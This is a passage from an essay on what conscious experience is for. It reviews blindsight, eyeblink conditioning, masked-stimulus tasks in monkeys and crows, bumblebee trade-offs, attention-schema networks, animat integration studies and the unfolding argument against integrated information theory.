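Dennett's user illusion, Sloman's self-monitoring, Graziano's attention schema and the global workspace all depend on how a system controls itself. In principle, a robot made of different materials could have any of them. If experience is one of these forms of control, it can be a higher-level property of an algorithm, and selection could favour it for saving time, energy or connections. Bidner and Francois's model requires competition for partners and private states that differ between types of agent, but it doesn't require a living body either.

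Unlimited associative learning and the common currency are harder to classify. A program can carry out the learning and compare the values, but an animal's values come from its need to stay alive, and some theorists think this need is essential to feeling. Antonio Damasio, for instance, has long argued that feelings guide behaviour by giving events a value for the individual. In a paper with Singer, he traces the sense that experiences are one's own to interoception, the brain's monitoring of the body. Humphrey now thinks that experience developed from bodily reactions to stimuli, which the brain turned into internal responses, and that only mammals and birds have it.

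Bennett and colleagues also begin with the body, but describe it mathematically. They argue that usually only the software adapts in a computer, while an animal's cells and organs adapt as well. They think this helps explain why people can learn to solve problems from far less data than a large language model needs. Selection could favour faster learning. But this advantage comes from adaptation at many levels, and it is a further claim that this adaptation has to be felt.

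*Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* says that consciousness isn't primarily about what a system does. Someone who accepts this can agree that every mechanism in this section is useful and still deny that any of them is conscious experience.

The two approaches differ on what determines whether a robot feels anything when it chooses between recharging its battery and avoiding a steep staircase. The robot could use the gazelle's table, with "battery" in place of "thirst", and make equally good decisions. If experience is a form of control, the answer depends on how the robot represents and uses the values in that table. But if experience depends on a living body, the robot may feel nothing however well it chooses, because it doesn't have to keep rebuilding itself to survive.

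## Do experiments show that these functions need experience?

No experiment can take away someone's experience and leave the rest of the brain as it was. But people sometimes respond to things they say they can't see, and psychologists can test which abilities survive in such cases. An ability that survives intact probably doesn't need experience, but one that disappears may have depended on experience or on something else in the brain that awareness also depends on.

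"Awareness" in these experiments usually means that someone can report a stimulus or a fact about it. This ability is closer to Block's access consciousness than to experience, so even a clear result needs some interpretation.

### Guessing without seeing

In 1974 the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues described D.B., a man with blindsight who saw nothing in the left half of his visual field after a brain operation. When they asked him to guess, he could point fairly accurately to a light there and tell an X from an O. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and her colleagues described another patient, T.N., who had lost his primary visual cortex on both sides to strokes. They asked him to walk down a cluttered corridor, and he went round the obstacles, although he said he couldn't see them.

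Pointing at things and steering round them therefore don't seem to need awareness. Making a plan that involves an object may need it, since patients with blindsight rarely use what they can guess about an object unless someone prompts them. But their brains also receive a much poorer visual signal than other people's, and that signal might be too poor for planning even if they experienced it.

In *Animal consciousness*, the psychologist Hampton describes a similar pattern in monkeys. After damage to the primary visual cortex, monkeys fail to report that a stimulus has appeared but can still report where it was. Hampton and two colleagues trained five healthy rhesus monkeys to report whether an object had briefly appeared on a screen, and to touch whichever of four places it had appeared in. These monkeys could also locate objects that they failed to detect.

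A single weak signal and a cautious rule for saying "yes" may be enough to explain such results. Suppose the brain scores the evidence for an object in each of four places as 1, 2, 6 and 2 out of 10. Anyone who has to pick a place will correctly pick the third, but anyone who reports an object only when the score reaches 8 will report nothing.

The philosopher Ian Phillips argued in 2021 that patients with blindsight may have faint conscious vision that they are reluctant to call seeing. If so, these patients don't show that anyone can see without experience. Earlier evidence from a patient known as G.Y. counts against Phillips's view. In 1997 Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey found that, even after allowing for his caution, G.Y. was more sensitive to some stimuli when choosing between two alternatives than when saying yes or no. People with normal vision didn't show this difference with faint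 stimuli.

### Learning when to blink

If a puff of air regularly follows a tone, people start to blink when they hear the tone. In 1998 the neuroscientists Robert Clark and Larry Squire compared two versions of this procedure. In delay conditioning, the tone continues until the puff arrives, and the two end together. In trace conditioning, the tone stops half a second to a second before the puff, so the brain has to link the two across the gap.

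They tested healthy volunteers and patients with amnesia, whose brain damage included the hippocampus, which is needed to form new memories of events. Afterwards they asked the volunteers what they had noticed about the order of the tone and the puff.

| | Delay conditioning | Trace conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers who noticed the pattern | Learned | Learned |
| Volunteers who didn't notice it | Learned | Didn't learn |
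| Patients with amnesia | Learned | Didn't learn |

Clark and Squire concluded that people need awareness of the pattern for trace conditioning but not for delay conditioning, and suggested that trace conditioning might therefore help researchers study awareness in animals. Fruit flies would pass such a test. *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods* reports trace conditioning in them, but infers only that they remember the first stimulus during the gap before the second.

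Other psychologists have disputed the contrast between the two procedures. In 2002 Peter Lovibond and David Shanks argued that there was little good evidence for any conditioning without awareness. Squire's group replied that year with more data in which delay conditioning was unrelated to awareness. In 2011 Lovibond and his colleagues reported that in both procedures, volunteers learned only if they had noticed the pattern.

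Gabrielle Weidemann, Lovibond and a colleague went further in 2016 by changing what people knew. They gave volunteers tasks that required attention to the stimuli. Many still failed to notice that one stimulus predicted the puff, and these volunteers didn't learn to blink at it. When the experimenters told people about the pattern, awareness and blinking increased sharply. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the experimenters controlled who knew.

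However, the volunteers who missed the pattern still heard the tone and felt the puff, so what they lacked was knowledge rather than experience. The dispute is about whether people can learn a connection without being able to state it, and neither answer would show that the feel of the puff contributes to the learning. An instruction also gives the brain new information, which might cause the blink whether or not having that information feels like anything.

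### Monkeys that choose the wrong chest

Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues (2021), in *Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals*, looked for a task in which people respond in opposite ways to stimuli they see and stimuli they don't. They showed 36 people two treasure chests on a screen. A star appeared at one chest, and the reward was always in the other. When the star was easy to see, people soon learned to choose the chest without it.

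In other trials the star lasted only 17 or 33 milliseconds before another image masked it, and people said they hadn't seen it. They then chose correctly less than half the time, which is worse than guessing, so the unseen star must have drawn them to the wrong chest.

Rhesus monkeys behaved the same way. They learned the rule when the star was easy to see, but when it appeared only briefly, they chose correctly just 43.5% of the time and didn't improve over hundreds of trials. Guessing would produce a result this far from 50% only about once in 5,500 experiments. Ben-Haim and colleagues found the same contrast in a second task and concluded that monkeys probably have both unconscious vision and something like human visual awareness.

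They called the result a double dissociation, which psychologists regard as strong evidence for two separate systems. Hampton objects that a double dissociation needs two manipulations with opposite effects on two abilities, whereas this experiment varied only how long the star lasted and measured only one ability. One system could produce both results. Suppose the star always pulls the eyes towards it with a strength of 2, while the learned rule pushes them away with a strength of 1 after a brief star and 5 after a long one. The eyes will then go towards brief stars and away from long ones.

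Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, calls the reasoning circular. People report being aware of the star when it is shown for longer, but the experiment was meant to test whether an animal that behaves like a person is aware of it too. Gutfreund suggests that a strong stimulus enters working memory, which lets the brain override the reflex to look at a flash, and that this could happen with or without awareness.

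Gutfreund makes the same objection to an experiment on crows that Andreas Nieder and his colleagues published in 2020. The crows had to report whether a very faint stimulus had appeared. After a short delay, a coloured signal showed them which response meant "yes", so they couldn't prepare a movement before then. During the delay, the activity of certain neurons predicted the crow's answer, even when the stimulus was equally faint each time. The crow's brain evidently stored a decision about whether the stimulus had appeared. Gutfreund argues that an unconscious decision would fit the data equally well.

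It is still reasonable to think that monkeys see much as people do, because their brains and behaviour are so similar to ours. But this argument assumes that similar brains have similar experiences, so it can't show what the experiences are for. Hampton points out that people can learn complicated movements and the rules of an artificial grammar without awareness, and asks why they should need consciousness just to look away from a star. He thinks more experiments of the same kind won't settle much without a theory that answers this question.

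### Bees that put up with heat

Gibbons, Versace and colleagues tested whether insects weigh harm against reward by giving 41 bumblebees from eight colonies a choice of four feeders (*Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, 2022). Two feeders of one colour always contained 40% sugar solution. Two of another colour contained 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the bee's group. After each bee had made several trips to the feeders, the experimenters heated the first pair to 55 °C, which is hot enough to harm a bee.

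When all four feeders contained 40% sugar, heating two of them cut those two feeders' share of the bees' feeding from about 50% to 30%. But the less sugar the cool feeders contained, the more the bees used the hot ones. The bees also made fewer landings without feeding, down from an average of 2.45 on the first trip to 1.09 on the last. This suggests that they had learned which feeders were which and no longer had to test each one. The trade-off between heat and sugar therefore relied on memories in the brain, not just on a reflex in the legs or mouthparts.

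The statistical evidence for the trade-off itself is modest. If heat had made no difference to how much the bees cared about the alternative, chance would have produced an effect this large about 4% of the time. Every bee also encountered the cool feeders first, so practice may have strengthened its preference for richer sugar by the second stage.

Like the gazelle's choice, the bees' choice could come from unfelt numbers. A simple program could subtract an invented heat penalty of 15 from the hot feeders' sugar concentration of 40%, giving them a score of 25. It would then choose them over cool feeders with 10% or 20% sugar, but not over those with 30% or 40%. Gibbons and colleagues say that the bees' behaviour is consistent with a capacity for pain but not formal proof of it. By Brown and Birch's standard, it is better evidence than a nematode's trade-off because the bees use learned colours,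 which makes their choices more flexible. Although the behaviour is evidence that bees may feel pain, it doesn't show that pain makes flexible choices possible.

### Taking away a model of attention

Graziano's idea that a brain benefits from a model of its own attention is easier to test in a computer, where an experimenter can delete the model and change nothing else. Wilterson and Graziano (2021) did this in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, using the small ball-catching neural network mentioned earlier. The ball fell through a grid of 100 pixels. At each step, about half the pixels outside the movable nine-pixel window turned black at random. A second grid, the attention schema, showed where the window was but gave no information about the ball.

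The agent gained half a point for each of the ten steps on which the ball was in the window and lost half a point for each step on which it wasn't, so a perfect tracking score was 5. Wilterson and Graziano trained five copies of the network on 150,000 games each. With the schema, they scored about 3.5 points. Switching the schema off after training greatly reduced the score. Networks that never had a schema reached only about 0.4 points. These networks could in principle have found the window, because it appeared as a clear patch in a noisy picture. Wilterson and Graziano accept that a larger network or one with more training might have learned to do this.

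In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent could develop an attention schema on its own. They gave it a second grid with a black square that it could move freely. The agent learned to use the square as a rough pointer to its window. A separate network could identify the window's exact position 60% of the time from the picture alone and 81% of the time with the square as well. The agent scored 3.74 out of 4 for tracking, but 0.93 when the experimenters moved the square at random.

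The square helped most with a moderate amount of noise, which made the window hard to locate. If every pixel outside the window was black, the window was obvious and the square hardly mattered. By analogy, selection should favour an attention schema in animals that need to control their attention and can't easily tell from their senses where it is. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) also found that agents with a schema were better at judging what other agents were attending to, and that their own attention was easier for others to judge. These agents did better on a painting task in which two agents had to predict each other.

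Wilterson and Graziano connect these results to experiments on people. A stimulus that someone isn't aware of can still attract their attention. But they can't deliberately keep their attention on it, ignore it when it distracts them, or shift attention to one side of it when that would help. Wilterson and Graziano suggest that control of attention may be one of the few abilities that always break down without awareness. This would explain why people can reach for an apple they aren't aware of seeing but would struggle to plan how to fetch a knife and peel it.

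The researchers answer "yes and no" when they ask whether their own agent is conscious. The agent has a simple version of the information that, on Graziano's theory, leads people to say they have experiences. Its scores would be the same whether or not it is conscious. If it feels nothing, a system can use a model of attention without experience, and the advantage comes from the model, not from experience. If it has a very simple form of consciousness, the experiment has shown what consciousness is good for.

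### Could an artificial agent like a drug?

In 2024, researchers at a conference on non-human consciousness in Kathmandu informally voted for hedonic place preference as the single test that gave the best evidence that an animal was conscious. Zebrafish, for example, return to places where experimenters have given them drugs such as cocaine. An animal that returns to a place where it found food may just be following an instinct to feed, but these drugs have no food value and fish never met them during their evolution. A natural explanation is that the fish like how the drug feels.

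*Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) describes this vote and explains how a simple computer program could pass the test. Its agent must keep three needs within safe limits in a virtual world. It receives only a few signals from its simulated body and surroundings, so it has to estimate which need is most urgent and how confident it should be that a given action will help. If a signal that used to come with food now appears in a place without any, the agent should infer that its need is about to be met and keep going back. Eventually the unmet need should become severe enough to correct the mistake. This is a prediction from the agent's design, and the paper reports no experiment that tests it.

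Solms and colleagues argue that feeling gives animals an enormous selective advantage in situations for which they have no instinct. For example, normal breathing won't save an animal in a burning building, but an animal that registers whether each new action is making its suffocation better or worse can change course before it dies. They add that the animal must register its needs separately. If it scored 8 out of 10 for overheating and 8 for suffocation, and cared only about the total of 16 out of 20, it might escape the flames and still suffocate. This usefully corrects the idea of a common currency. The agent does use a single number to choose an action, but it calculates that number from a model that keeps the needs separate.

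None of this obviously requires feeling. A controller could store temperature and oxygen as separate numbers and check whether each was getting worse. Solms and colleagues reply that such a state is good or bad only from the agent's point of view, and that the agent is uncertain about it. But drought is bad for an oak, and weather programs estimate the uncertainty of their own forecasts, yet few people infer from this that either one feels anything.

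Solms and colleagues admit that an unconscious agent with a faulty sensor could also pass the test, at least until it ran out of fuel. They therefore say that what matters is the mechanism, not the behaviour. That is sensible, but they then need an independent argument that feeling consists of this mechanism, because running the program would show only whether it behaved as they expect.

### Do brains become more integrated as they adapt?

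Integrated information theory allows a different kind of test because it provides a way to measure a system's integration, or how strongly its parts constrain one another. If experience evolved because integration was useful, integration should increase as brains adapt. Researchers can look for this increase in simulated animals, or "animats".

In *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats*, Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011) evolved animats that had to cross a maze of walls. Each wall had one door, and a signal in the doorway showed whether the next door was to the right. The signal vanished when the animat left the doorway, so an animat had to remember it to do well. Its brain had six sensors, two motors and four internal units, each either on or off.

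In each of 64 separate runs, Edlund and colleagues evolved a population of 300 initially random programs for 50,000 generations through mutation and selection. Runs that produced fitter animats almost always produced more integrated ones, with a rank correlation of 0.937, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. Several other measures of information processing correlated less strongly with fitness.

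Fitness and integration can rise together without integration causing the rise in fitness. The animat that Edlund and colleagues examined most closely scored 88% of the maximum, though the central part of its navigation circuit was feedforward, meaning that signals passed through it in only one direction. This animat stored the doorway signal in a single unit that maintained its own value. Another animat used feedback between its memory and its motors but scored only 74%.

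*Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues, 2014) tested more directly when integration helps. Its animats had to catch falling blocks of some sizes and avoid others. Each had two sensors with a gap between them and at most four internal units, so it often had to combine what it sensed over several steps. The animats evolved in four games, with 50 runs of 60,000 generations for each game.

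| Sizes to catch | Sizes to avoid | Average final score | Best score without integration | Best score with integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 83% | 96.1% | 100% |
| 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 80% | 89.8% | 97.7% |

In the first game, animats could tell the blocks apart from a single reading of both sensors. Thirteen runs ended with a perfect animat, and seven of those animats had no integration. One lineage became integrated and then lost its integration just as its score jumped. In the second game, animats had to use memory to tell the blocks apart, and 16 of the 22 perfect animats had integrated brains. In the last game, they had to remember at least three steps, and all eight animats that scored over 90% were integrated.

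Integration also seemed to make evolution more flexible, because an integrated brain could change in more ways and still play perfectly. Among animats that played the first game perfectly, Albantakis and colleagues counted 341 different sets of rules in those with integrated brains and 60 in those without. *How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats* found that animats evolved less integrated brains in the two settings where their success did not depend on interacting with others.

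So selection can favour integrated brains when the task is hard and units are scarce. Albantakis and colleagues say this would help explain why consciousness evolved, if integrated information theory is right about what consciousness is. The simulations can't test whether the theory is right, because nobody knows whether four connected units have any experience.

### The unfolding argument

In 2019 Adrien Doerig and his colleagues argued that no behavioural experiment could ever test it. They start from the mathematical fact that, over any limited number of steps, a feedforward network can produce exactly the same outputs from the same inputs as a recurrent network, in which signals can loop back to where they came from.

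The automaton with parts X and Y, from the reply to Putnam, shows how this works. With *I<sub>t</sub>* standing for 1 if there is an input at step *t* and 0 if there isn't, its rules are:

*X<sub>t</sub> = Y<sub>t−1</sub>*

*Y<sub>t</sub> = X<sub>t−1</sub> if I<sub>t</sub> = 0, or 1 − X<sub>t−1</sub> if I<sub>t</sub> = 1*

A recurrent machine needs only two memory cells, which affect each other over and over again. To unfold it:

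1. Build a new pair of cells for every step: X<sub>0</sub> and Y<sub>0</sub>, then X<sub>1</sub> and Y<sub>1</sub>, and so on.
2. Connect each pair only to the next, following the same rules.
3. Send the input for each step to the pair that belongs to that step.

If both machines start at [0, 1] and an input arrives only at the second step, both go through [1, 0], [0, 0] and [0, 0]. But no cell in the unfolded machine ever affects an earlier one. According to integrated information theory, the recurrent machine has some integration and the unfolded one has none.

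If someone unfolded a whole human brain for the length of an experiment, it would press the same buttons and describe the same sunset, yet integrated information theory implies that it would feel nothing. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) explains that behaviour can't directly test the theory, because the structure that supposedly produces consciousness isn't tied to any particular behaviour. If researchers trust the unfolded brain's reports, the theory is false, but if they don't, they have no clear reason to trust the reports of ordinary people, which are their main evidence for any theory of consciousness. Kleiner and Hoel mention in *Falsification and consciousness* (2020) that some have taken this to put integrated information theory outside science.

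The argument also affects recurrent processing theory, which holds that visual signals become conscious only when later stages of the visual system send signals back to earlier ones. Chandaria and colleagues point out that this theory can be read as a claim about the physical loops or about the computation. With unlimited resources, a deep feedforward network could imitate the loops, but its parts would not constrain one another.

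Anyone who places experience at the level of an algorithm can say that both machines are conscious, because the unfolded machine goes through the same values in the same order. But this view has a similar problem, because a large enough lookup table could give the same answers by quite different steps. To find out which algorithm a brain uses, researchers have to look at more than its answers, for example at how long it takes, what mistakes it makes and what happens inside it.

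#### Wiring is expensive

An animal that got the same behaviour from a brain with fewer parts would have a selective advantage, because brains use a lot of energy. The human brain uses about 20% of a resting person's energy, although it makes up only about 2% of their weight. An unfolded brain needs a fresh copy of its units for every step. An unfolded human brain would be impossibly large, and even an animat with four internal units would need 4 × 36 = 144 of them to last through one of Albantakis and colleagues' 36-step games, as well as extra wiring to send each input to the right copy.

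Tononi and Koch gave this kind of reply in *Consciousness*, arguing that integrated brains can fit more functions into a limited number of elements and connections. Albantakis and Tononi (2015) explained the success of integrated animats the same way in *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change*. The simulations limited the number of units but did not penalize energy use, so they support the reply's point about wiring better than its point about energy.

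This explains why evolution would produce recurrent brains, even though feedforward ones could in principle behave the same. It doesn't show that experience was useful. Tononi and Koch say their theory doesn't address the function of experience as such, just as physics doesn't explain what mass is for. If experience is the integrated structure, selection for compact wiring helped spread it, but the benefit may have come from the compactness. Integration would then be a by-product, like the weight of the polar bear's warm coat.

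### What else changes when awareness goes?

In each of these experiments on people and animals, a single change in the brain could have removed both the awareness and the ability, as a blown fuse can turn off both a lamp and a radio. The loss of awareness may therefore not have caused the loss of the ability. D.B. had lost brain tissue as well as awareness. The volunteers who failed to learn when to blink lacked information about the tone, and the monkeys' brief star was a weaker stimulus than the long one.

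Better experiments compare conditions in which people perform equally well but differ in awareness. In 2006 Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham briefly showed people a shape and then masked it after varying delays. At two of the delays, people identified the shape about equally well but reported seeing it more often at one than at the other. Researchers can use such pairs to test whether people can do more with a shape, such as use it to plan or learn, when they are more aware of it but no better at identifying it.

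If greater awareness gave people an advantage in such an experiment, signal strength would be a much less likely explanation. But something in the brain must differ between the two delays, since people give different reports. Lau and Passingham found more activity in part of the prefrontal cortex when people reported seeing more. Someone who thinks experience has no effects could say that this activity produces both the advantage and the experience.

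Nobody can remove experience alone from a brain to see whether its functions continue. Functionalists think the idea makes no sense, because they see experience as one of those functions. To find out which one, they can rule out any function that people perform normally without awareness, and look more closely at functions that always fail without it. If further experiments confirm that blindsight involves no conscious vision, experience is not simply the ability to locate objects. Deliberate control of attention is a stronger candidate, unless someone finds people who can control their attention to things they aren't aware of.
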